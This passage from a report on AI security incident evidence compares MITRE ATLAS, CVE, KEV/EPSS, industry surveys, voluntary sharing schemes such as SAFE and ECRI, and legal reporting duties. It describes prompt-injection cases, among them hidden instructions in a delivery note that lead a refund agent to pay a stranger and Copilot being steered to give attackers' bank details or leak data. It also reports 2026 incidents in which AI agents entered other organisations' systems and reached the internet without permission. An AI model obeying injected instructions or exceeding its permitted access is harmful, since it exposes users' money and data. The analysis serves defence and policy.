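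| Vulnerability found by researchers | Researchers found that a connector on sale passes hidden text to the model | Whether any criminal would use it |
| Attack attempted on a live system | A stranger uploaded such a note to a real shop's website | Whether such attacks cost shops anything |
| Attack that caused loss | The shop's agent paid the stranger | How often this happens to other shops |

An attack on a live system stays in the third row even if it worked, as long as nobody has established a loss.

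A published demonstration is a poor reason to rank an attack as a top risk, because researchers choose which attacks to study. If one attack has ten published demonstrations and another has none, the first may just be more interesting or easier to test.

### How much of MITRE ATLAS comes from real attacks

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public library of techniques for attacking AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. Its case studies show how someone combined several techniques. Bieringer and colleagues counted 31 case studies in June 2025. The May 2026 release had 57, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts.

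The ATLAS case studies are a mixture of observed attacks and realistic demonstrations (MITRE, 2023). CyberDefenders less accurately calls them "real attacks on real systems", although the first example in its guide is an exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers attacked one of Microsoft's models. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) similarly describes ATLAS as a compilation of "real-world AI incident reports".

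The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels each case study either "Exercise" or "Incident". Two labels cannot separate four kinds of evidence, so the table below sorts case studies 25 to 37 by what their descriptions establish. MITRE labels nine of these thirteen as exercises and four as incidents.

| Kind of evidence | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 1 | Testers used a swapped face to pass a mobile identity check |
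| Vulnerability found by researchers | 8 | A shared document could make Google's Bard chatbot leak a user's conversation |
| Attack on a live system, with no established loss | 3 | Criminals used stolen passwords to run AI models in other people's accounts |
| Attack that caused an established loss | 0 | None |
| None of these | 1 | Criminals could buy a tool for faking identity checks |

The stolen passwords very probably cost the account holders money. The security company Sysdig, which discovered the thefts, estimated a worst case of $46,000 a day for one model, but the case study doesn't include any actual charges. In another of the three live attacks, somebody uploaded AI models containing malware to Hugging Face, but MITRE names no victim. In the third, fraudsters altered brand logos to get fake websites past a detector, but other parts of the detector caught the sites.

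The case that fits no row is about ProKYC, a tool that produces fake documents and selfie videos for opening accounts. MITRE labels the case an incident, but the case study describes how a buyer could use the tool and does not record an attack on any particular company.

Some exercises come close to being attacks. In one, a researcher opened accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real organisations, and employees of those organisations asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models they uploaded and could have replaced them with malicious versions. The exercise deceived real employees, but the researcher was looking for a weakness, so the table counts it as a vulnerability.

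ATLAS also contains attacks that caused financial losses. MITRE reported in 2023 that an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of over $77 million. The thirteen cases are not a random sample, so their proportions may not hold for all 57.

The growth of ATLAS is also weak evidence that attacks are increasing. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE staff describe a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that helped develop more than 20 new case studies. MITRE also made submissions easier and began publishing monthly updates. Security companies have their own reasons to contribute. Trend Micro, which sells security software, promoted its case study as "both rare and highly impactful". Its researchers had found over 8,000 poorly protected stores of software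 on the internet, some of which contained AI models, but the case study does not report that any criminal had tampered with the models.

Misunderstandings about the library can produce inflated figures. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites an analysis, based on a dataset named after ATLAS, in which 53.6% of 500 adversarial attacks targeted the model itself. ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May 2026, so most of the 500 attacks can't be ATLAS case studies. The percentage therefore does not show how documented attacks divide between models, data and deployments.

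MITRE has made it easier to tell research from crime. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has one of three maturity levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** testers have used it effectively on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter explain that users can now filter ATLAS by these levels to set priorities. This is useful, but the levels reflect how good the evidence for a technique is, not how common the technique is. For example, MITRE rates searching academic journals for information about a target as only "Feasible", although any attacker can do it. Collecting publicly available models and data is rated "Realized", but it is only a preparatory step and does no harm by itself. One incident is also enough for the highest level,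 so a technique that attackers used once in 2020 has the same rating as one they use every day.

### What CVE and the AI Vulnerability Database record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list dates from 1999 and gives a number to each publicly known software flaw. It contains hundreds of thousands of flaws. For example, CVE-2023-25661 is a flaw in TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models. A record normally lists the affected versions, so a company can check whether it uses one of them and install a corrected version.

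The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a nonprofit project, does something similar for AI but is very small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, along with 10 reports of specific cases. Bieringer and colleagues counted 53 entries in June 2025, though they may have used different counting criteria.

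AVID also uses the word "vulnerability" more broadly than security teams do, covering ethics and performance as well as security. One 2025 report describes a model that gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]". The bias is a real fault, but it needs no attacker. Someone had already pointed it out on Twitter in March 2022, three years before the report.

AVID needs more contributors, as the same review points out, but that is only part of the problem. CVE works best when a flaw affects specific versions of a product, others can reproduce it, and a patch can fix it. Many AI weaknesses lack at least one of these properties.

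Small changes to an input can fool almost any model, so Bieringer and colleagues see little value in recording that one more model has this weakness. A general model may also serve many purposes, and the purpose determines whether a fault is dangerous. Confusing red with green could cause a crash in a self-driving car, but at a supermarket checkout it might only mix up two kinds of apple. And since a provider can update a model without renaming it, an entry about one version may not apply to the next.

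In one ATLAS case study, researchers from the security company Zenity built a customer-service agent with Microsoft's tools and used prompt injection to make it send out private customer data. Microsoft's fix stopped the researchers' prompts from working, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still succeed. Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that providers could strengthen their defences against many examples at once and have some time to prepare before publication.

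An AI attack may work on one query and fail on another, and there may be hundreds of ways to alter the input. It is unclear whether each successful alteration is a new vulnerability or another example of an old one. Outsiders often cannot check because the owner keeps the model and its data secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that researchers reproduce the cause on a public model. For example, if a certain string of text makes a private model repeat its training data, they could show the same effect on a public one. This approach fails if they have misidentified the cause.

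Companies may also disagree about who is responsible for a weakness. Researchers at Lumia Security showed that an attacker could take login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, then read and interfere with a victim's conversations. MITRE records the companies' responses. Microsoft said the attack did not cross a security boundary in a way that qualified for a CVE number. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, meaning the attacker must already have access to the victim's computer. OpenAI said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour. Each answer may be reasonable under that company's rules, but a security team that searched only the CVE list would not find the problem.

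The CVE list still covers some AI vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by email, received a CVE number. According to Bieringer and colleagues, the bug bounty platform huntr had more than 1,500 entries in June 2025 and links to the CVE list. CVE can handle a flaw in the software around a model much like any other software flaw, but it is least suited to cases where the model follows the wrong instructions.

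### How KEV and EPSS identify the flaws attackers use

Ordinary software also has far more known flaws than anyone can fix, and attackers never use most of them. Security teams therefore have two public tools for deciding which flaws to fix first.

The first is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2021. CISA adds a flaw if it meets three conditions:

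1. The flaw has a CVE number.
2. There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to.
3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update.

Neither a researcher's demonstration nor scanning the internet for computers with the flaw meets the second condition. KEV therefore excludes vulnerabilities that only researchers have exploited. It includes those that attackers have tried to exploit, whether or not the attempts caused loss.

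The second tool is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. EPSS is a statistical model, trained on past flaws, that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the affected product, the text of the CVE record and whether working attack code is public. Security companies supply records of attacks their sensors detected, which are used to train the model on which kinds of flaw attackers exploited.

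Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a score of 5%. If the scores are accurate, attackers will exploit about 50 of the flaws somewhere in the next 30 days. The score does not measure the probability of an attack on a particular company or the damage an attack would do, but it helps a security team decide which of two equally serious flaws to repair first.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI reporting should similarly aim to find out which weaknesses attackers exploit, rather than which ones exist. In an AI version of KEV, the entry for the delivery note would need to replace the CVE number with a stable name for a combination of conditions, such as "instructions hidden in an uploaded file, read through this connector, by an agent that can pay refunds". The evidence of exploitation would have to come from the logs of shops, providers and connector suppliers. MITRE's confidential incident-sharing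 scheme could supply some of it.

CISA's requirement for a clear remedy would have to change in a list of AI weaknesses, because many of the weaknesses that most need attention have no complete repair and would be left out. For example, no update makes a language model immune to hidden instructions, but the entry could recommend a limit that reduces the damage, such as human approval for refunds above $50.

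An AI version of EPSS would need much more data, because the statistical model would have to learn from weaknesses that attackers ignored as well as those they used. Many organisations would therefore have to watch for the same list of attacks and report even when they saw none. They would also have to record the model version and the agent's permissions, since a weakness may become more attractive to criminals once agents can spend money.

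The attacks would also be difficult to detect. Security software can recognise many ordinary attacks by an exact pattern, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. This can also work for AI models that contain malware, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* reproduces fingerprints for four such files from Hugging Face. But an attacker can rewrite a prompt injection in many ways, and even a small change to a file alters its ordinary fingerprint. The review therefore recommends methods that recognise close matches, though it does not test them on attacks.

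Existing collections of prompt injections would not provide the missing data. HackAPrompt, the largest the review describes, has 602,000 samples, but the review does not recommend it because they are unlabeled and cover a narrow range of attacks. The samples could help engineers test a filter, but they come from a competition, so they do not show what criminals try against shops.

### Why surveys give such different percentages

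Surveys of companies could reveal attacks that never appear in the news or in a case library. Their headline figures are 13% in a report by IBM, 34% in one by Tenable and 76% in one by Kroll. All three companies sell security products or services and benefit when readers worry about attacks, but the differences between the surveys also matter.

For IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had suffered one. The share among all companies is probably lower than 13%, because the sample included only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind.

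Tenable's 34% figure is the share of organisations running AI workloads that reported an AI-related breach. It comes from a 2025 survey that Tenable commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which received 1,025 responses from IT and security professionals. Respondents blamed ordinary software flaws and insiders as well as flaws in AI models. An "AI-related breach" can therefore be a conventional break-in that reached a system that includes AI, and would not necessarily appear in a library like ATLAS.

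With samples of this size, chance alone would normally move each figure by only three or four percentage points. The choice of companies and the wording of the question can move a figure much further. In the invented example below, all three percentages come from the same 1,000 companies, only 380 of which run their own AI systems.

| Question | Companies answering yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All companies: did anyone breach an AI system you run in the past year? | 130 of 1,000 | 13% |
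| Companies that run AI systems: the same question | 130 of 380 | 34% |
| Companies that run AI systems: did you have any AI security problem in the past two years, including failed attacks and staff leaking data to chatbots? | 290 of 380 | 76% |

This shows that figures like those from IBM, Tenable and Kroll need not contradict each other, and that averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning. It is not a reconstruction of what the three companies did.

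To make her decision, the retailer's security manager might need to know what share of shops with refund agents had paid out money because of a prompt injection in the past year. None of the three headline figures measures that. Even a perfectly worded survey would miss attacks that companies had not noticed, and it would count a company that had suffered fifty attacks the same as one that had suffered only one.

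### Whether attackers use the methods that researchers study

In 2022 Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on attacking AI had drifted away from what attackers do. A gradient shows how slightly changing each part of an input would change a model's output. Researchers often use gradients to find tiny changes to an image that make a model misread it. Calculating a gradient directly requires the model's internal details, which an outside attacker rarely has.

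One of the ATLAS case studies draws on this paper. In December 2022, researchers at the security company Norton reported fake websites they had found in the logs of a commercial detector. MITRE describes the fraudsters' methods as simple manual changes to brand logos. The changes fooled the part of the detector that compares logos, but other parts, such as one that looks for login forms, still flagged the pages.

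The case supports the paper's points that attackers may choose low-effort methods over sophisticated ones, and that fooling one model is often not enough to defeat a whole product. It is weaker evidence about how often attackers succeed, because a page that fooled every part of the detector would look harmless in the logs, so researchers would have been less likely to find it.

Gradient-based attacks can work against real products in tests. In another ATLAS exercise, researchers attacked the malware detector of Kaspersky, a security company. They could not see inside the detector, so they trained an imitation and used its gradients to disguise malware. Most of the disguised files also evaded the real detector. A skilled attacker could therefore use this method, but the exercise is not evidence that criminals do.

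Later cases mostly support the 2022 argument. Of the thirteen case studies sorted above, MITRE labels four as incidents. These involve stolen passwords, malware hidden in model files, altered logos and a deepfake tool. None of the descriptions includes an attacker calculating gradients against a target. Bieringer and colleagues also state that ordinary cybersecurity incidents are still more common than attacks on AI models. They cite a collection of only 32 anonymously reported incidents, compiled by their co-author Grosse and others, so the true balance is uncertain.

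Language models have since narrowed the gap between researchers' attacks and criminals' attacks, because an attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary words. In an August 2024 exercise, Zenity's researchers emailed false bank details to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user, with instructions to treat that email as the only source. When the user asked where to send a payment, Copilot gave the researchers' account details. The hackers who began taking over Instagram accounts in April 2026 also did it by tricking an AI assistant. For this kind of attack, researchers' tests are now a reasonable guide to what criminals can do, though not to how often they do it.

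Other research topics remain harder to judge. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five types of attack that researchers have studied but that ATLAS did not show at the time. They include attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a model to deduce private facts about a person, and prompt stealing, in which an attacker recovers the instructions somebody wrote for a model. Criminals may have no use for these methods, or they may have used them without anyone noticing, because an attacker can carry out some of them with a series of ordinary-looking questions.

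## How voluntary schemes for sharing AI incidents work

The furniture retailer's security manager cannot learn from case libraries and surveys how often an attack like the delivery note succeeds at other shops. The other shops could tell her if they had a safe way to do so. In a voluntary sharing scheme, a company sends details of an incident in confidence to an organisation that removes identifying information and passes the rest to other members. Several schemes accept reports about AI or plan to, but there is little evidence that any of them has shared many incidents yet.

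### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative

MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the ATLAS library, opened a website for AI incident reports in September 2024 and announced the scheme on 2 October. More than 15 companies had worked on it, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Citigroup. According to MITRE (2024) and to Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, a report goes through four steps:

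1. Anyone fills in a form on the public website.
2. The form covers the affected parts of the AI system, its users, the attacker and how the incident came to light.
3. MITRE removes sensitive and identifying details and stores the report in a format based on STIX 2.1, a standard that security companies use to exchange descriptions of attacks.
4. MITRE passes the anonymised report to a group of trusted organisations, and considers the submitter's organisation for membership of that group.

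A STIX "bundle" is a set of linked records that software can read. In the delivery note case, one record might describe the hidden instructions, another the refund agent, and a third the connection between them. Members' security software could then search for similar cases without a person reading every report.

The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so the retailer could report what happened that weekend before it knew the cause. Christina Liaghati, who managed MITRE's work on trustworthy AI, said the form has few required fields because MITRE wanted to make reporting easy, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024). But a busy submitter may leave out the model version or the agent's permissions, which other companies would need.

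Offering access in return for a report should reduce free riding, but perhaps not by much. MITRE promises only to consider the submitter's organisation for access, and its announcement includes no duty to keep reporting. A company could submit one minor case and then read other members' reports for years.

MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents the scheme has received or shared. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, listed faster incident sharing among MITRE's four aims for that year. Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 review of the wider project reported a first "rapid response" analysis of an emerging incident and easier ways to submit material to ATLAS, but did not mention the sharing scheme. Liaghati said in 2024 that the scheme was meant to help companies decide which AI risks to reduce first, but there is no public evidence on whether it has done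 so.

### The SAFE proposal

In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach, the chip company Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develop and share tools for AI security. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance. On 4 August the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The foundation asked the public for comments on the draft, whose contributors include Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026).

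The alliance had more than 120 member organisations at the time. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would have to report any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would have to report these events even if nobody intended them or people believed the agent was working in a simulation. Developers therefore could not excuse a break-in because it happened during a test, as several developers did in 2026.

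Members would also report some near misses. One security director quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails does not make the news.

The draft includes several deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
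|---|---|
| As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data was credibly exposed | Notify those affected |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report where appropriate, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

These deadlines could have made a difference in 2026. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and this had counted as a near miss, its confidential report would have been due on 1 June, 40 days before the breach of Hugging Face began. SAFE would have helped less with Anthropic's break-ins, because Anthropic took at least 82 days to discover the earliest one and could not have reported it sooner.

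The furniture retailer would have to report the eleven leaked addresses but possibly not the 340 wrong refunds, because the agent issued those within the retailer's own systems and they exposed nothing. SAFE would therefore miss many of the ordinary failures that MITRE's form can accept.

The draft recommends independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls against them. Members would save prompts, records of the agent's steps, and details of its permissions and credentials, so that investigators could find out what went wrong.

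SAFE would not protect members from lawsuits over what they disclose. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk of a lawsuit made up half of the retailer's expected cost of sharing, and SAFE would lower that risk only by keeping the first report confidential. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This is weak evidence that they will share, since a company can easily support a draft that does not yet oblige it to report anything.

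There is no sign that SAFE has started to collect reports. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. On 9 October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants to the alliance. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy acknowledged that companies would always ask whether sharing was best for them. The software company GitLab joined the alliance later that month. Its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), describes the tools and documentation it can contribute but does not mention SAFE.

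Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members of the alliance. All the 2026 cases described earlier involved agents from these four companies, so SAFE might begin without the companies that hold the most relevant records.

### The laboratories' exchange and the proposed AI-ISAC

The largest AI developers have their own exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Only members receive this information, so outsiders cannot judge how much is exchanged. Businesses that use AI but don't develop it, such as a furniture shop, cannot join.

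Anthropic began the search that uncovered its break-ins after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July 2026. This suggests that either OpenAI had not told the Forum's members about the warning signs it saw in May and June, or what it told them had not led Anthropic to search. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), but it would mainly set practical benchmarks for the three companies' safety promises, not exchange incident reports.

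An information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) could include a wider range of companies. The US government's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, but a year later Trout and colleagues were still urging the government to make it possible. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would be an obvious partner, but by February 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff. Two existing centres that serve state and local governments had lost funding, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*.

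In July 2026, the White House launched a different body, Gold Eagle, through which AI companies, security companies, banks and utilities coordinate the repair of software flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It is a response to AI models that can find such flaws in large numbers. It could help a bank avoid repairing a flaw that someone else is already working on, but it was not set up to collect reports of AI agents paying the wrong people.

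The legal basis for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, and covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan*, an opinion piece from September 2025, warned that the law would expire at the end of that month because the House and Senate disagreed about changes to it. On 12 November 2026, CNA reported that the law was due to expire in December. A company planning a sharing programme lasting several years cannot be sure that the protection will last as long.

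Renewing the law would help more with attacks on AI systems than with accidental failures. The hidden instructions in the delivery note would probably count as information about a threat. If a model update had made the agent misread the returns policy, the law would probably not apply, because there would be no attacker. The presidential task force has discussed ways for companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but only for critical infrastructure such as banks and energy suppliers.

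### ECRI's reporting channel for healthcare

ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, has collected reports of faulty medical devices through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. On 25 August 2026, it opened the network to reports about AI. Clinicians and hospitals can now report an AI tool that gave a wrong answer or behaved unsafely, whether or not the error reached a patient.

ECRI (2026) says its clinical and engineering experts investigate every report and tell the submitter what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they send a description and recommendations to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The service is free and confidential.

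When a hospital reports that its AI scribe invented a symptom, the investigation gives it expert help with the problem, so it has a reason to report besides wanting to help others. The retailer would get much less from a scheme that only anonymises its report and passes it on.

ECRI's channel for AI is too new to judge by its results. An ECRI survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, suggests that there is plenty to report. In the past year, 31% had seen AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% did not know whether they had seen any wrong output, so many errors may never reach the channel. ECRI doesn't claim that the sample represents all hospitals, and the people most worried about AI may have been more likely to answer.

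### What made aviation reporting work

Advocates of AI reporting schemes most often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), on which the alliance modelled SAFE. NASA, the US space agency, runs ASRS for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots.

Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. She reports it to NASA, and an analyst may phone her for more details. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies her as proof that she reported, removes any other identifying information from the account, and adds it to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not normally fine her or suspend her licence. To qualify for this protection, she must have made the mistake unintentionally, reported it within ten days and committed no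 other violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify.

NASA runs the reporting system for pilots but does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to distrust it than they would a regulator. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems successfully combine learning from mistakes with punishing them, because people who expect a fine stop reporting voluntarily. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad.

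The immunity would be difficult to copy for AI. The FAA can offer it because the FAA imposes the penalty that pilots fear. The retailer mainly fears lawsuits and lost customers, and no AI agency can waive a customer's right to sue. A data protection regulator could agree not to fine the retailer over the eleven addresses, but the eleven customers could still sue. Only a change in the law could give companies broader protection.

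ASRS also depends on individuals, such as pilots, who can report without asking their airline, whereas AI schemes rely mostly on companies, which have to consider legal risks and their share prices. Anyone can use MITRE's form, including the retailer's engineers, but an engineer who did so might breach her employment contract.

An operator that is not a regulator would be easier to find, but it would also need to be independent and well funded. Trout and colleagues suggest that NIST, the US standards institute, run a voluntary, anonymised database. NIST does not regulate AI companies, but its AI testing centre shows how fragile such an arrangement can be. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year. Two former officials said that the White House had recently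 asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Companies might hesitate to send embarrassing records to a body so close to politicians.

Aviation also has trained investigators and standard equipment. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a report about a confusing cockpit display is useful to all of them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases cover many industries and have no comparable system of investigation. AI deployers do share some components. Three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a warning about one of those models could help thousands of companies. But each company adds its own instructions, tools and permissions, so two companies using the same model may face quite different risks.

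It is hard to measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the decades in which flying became much safer. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting because of the trust it has earned. Their review excludes security incidents, in which attackers compromise AI systems, and they note that sharing details of weaknesses carries its own risks. ASRS is therefore a better precedent for reporting accidental failures than for reporting attacks.

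### Pooled claims in anaesthesia

Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project, which began in the 1980s. Anaesthetists read the files of finished malpractice claims held by many insurers and recorded each case on a standard form. A single hospital might see one death from an unnoticed breathing problem in several years. With claims from many hospitals, reviewers could see that such problems were common among serious injuries and judge whether better monitoring would have prevented them.

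According to Trout and colleagues, the project produced best practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities" and made insurance easier to get. Hospitals were also buying better monitoring equipment at the time, and professional bodies were introducing new standards, so the effect of the claims data is hard to isolate.

The project avoided one of the main obstacles to sharing because its reviewers used only closed claims, so a file could no longer affect the case it described. Insurers already held the records and wanted fewer claims, so the project did not have to persuade each hospital to disclose its mistakes.

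Insurers could do the same for AI if policies clearly identified AI losses, which few do at present, and if the lessons stayed useful until the claims closed. Unlike the human body, AI models change while a lawsuit is under way, and Trout and colleagues warn that insurers' data on AI will go out of date quickly. If the retailer's claim took three years to settle, the model that paid the refunds would probably no longer be in use, though the lesson about the missing refund limit would still be useful.

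Insurers would see only losses that somebody claimed for. A project that pooled AI claims might reveal a common cause of the most expensive incidents, as the anaesthetists' project did, but it would reveal little about low-cost failures that happen every day.

### Uneven contributions in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity companies have exchanged data through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) since the late 1990s, and the alliance is relying on that culture of sharing to make up for SAFE's lack of legal protection. ISACs show that competitors can share information about threats, but they are weaker evidence that members will contribute equally, because some may use what others share without contributing much themselves.

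The clearest figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government scheme rather than an ISAC. CISA launched it in 2016 so that organisations could exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of indicators in the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022. CISA blamed the decline partly on one federal partner that stopped sharing because of security concerns. The government's inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

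A scheme can therefore have many members and still depend on one or two of them. SAFE's membership of over 120 organisations does not show how many reports it would receive. If only five members sent reports and one of them left, the number of reports could collapse even if AI agents failed as often as before. Letting submitters hide their identity did not prevent the decline at CISA. The agency finished an update allowing this in March 2022, but that year's total was still about 96% lower than in 2021.

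Indicators are also easier to share than most AI incidents. A company can share the address of a malicious server without admitting that the attacker got in, and software can block that address automatically. A useful report on the refund agent would have to describe what the agent was allowed to do, which may embarrass the managers who allowed it.

### What anonymisation removes

The details that identify a company are often the ones other companies need, as the delivery note showed. In the invented example below, each row adds one detail to the retailer's report.

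| Detail in the report | Companies that fit the description | What another shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent paid out money after reading hidden instructions | 20,000 | This can happen |
| The company is an online retailer | 3,000 | It has happened in our sector |
| The agent used a certain version of a certain model | 600 | We use the same model |
| It read files through a certain connector | 40 | We should switch off our connector today |
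| It could pay refunds with no upper limit | 3 | Our $50 limit would have reduced the loss |

A cautious operator that removed the sector, the model and the configuration would publish only the first row. The retailer would then be hard to identify, because it could be any of 20,000 companies. But the security manager at another shop already knew that such an attack was possible, and the published row would not help her judge whether it was likely to affect her. With the full report, she would know exactly what to check, but a competitor could probably guess who had sent it, and could do so easily if one of the eleven customers had spoken to a newspaper.

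Incident reports are easier to anonymize in aviation than in AI. NASA can remove the airline's name from a report and leave the aircraft type, because many airlines fly that type. An AI agent's configuration may be unique to one company, so it can identify the company almost as well as its name would.

An operator can limit the damage by giving different readers different amounts of detail. For example, it could give the full report to the connector's supplier, which can repair the fault, and a shorter version to everyone else. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a system that sends a single report of a flaw to every relevant developer, coordinator and database. A similar system could save the retailer from having to find the right contact at each company, but the retailer would still have to trust every recipient of the full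 version.

A more promising idea in SAFE's draft is to turn incidents into reusable tests. The operator could make a harmless delivery note with similar hidden instructions and give it to all members. The security manager would upload it to her own refund agent and see whether the agent followed the instructions. This would give her direct evidence of whether the attack worked on her system, without revealing who had suffered it or which connector they used.

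However, an attacker who obtained the test could adapt it, so the operator would have to control who received it. A test would also be less useful if the cause was a faulty model update that the provider had since replaced. Even a perfect test would only show the security manager that her agent was vulnerable. To decide whether to use one of her three defences against this attack, she would also need to know how many shops with similar agents had suffered it, which she could not learn from anonymised reports that left out the sector and the configuration.

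## What the law requires to be reported, and who sees it

Voluntary schemes receive only what companies choose to send. A law can compel companies to report incidents they would rather keep private, but existing laws apply to few companies and mostly to very serious harm. In early December 2026, only two of the five regimes in the table below had binding duties in force.

The EU's AI Act calls a system high-risk if its mistakes could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example when it ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The EU rows follow *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a training firm's website. The California row follows the text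 of the law on CounselStack, and the New York row follows National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority in the country where it happened | No regular summary | No; from 2 December 2027 |
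| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | The EU's AI Office | No regular summary | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | Yes |
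| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours after having reasonable grounds to believe it occurred; also 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | DIGIT, a state office; police or a similar authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly summary | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| US federal process | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, with no settled threshold | "Immediately" | Not settled | Nothing required | No binding rule |

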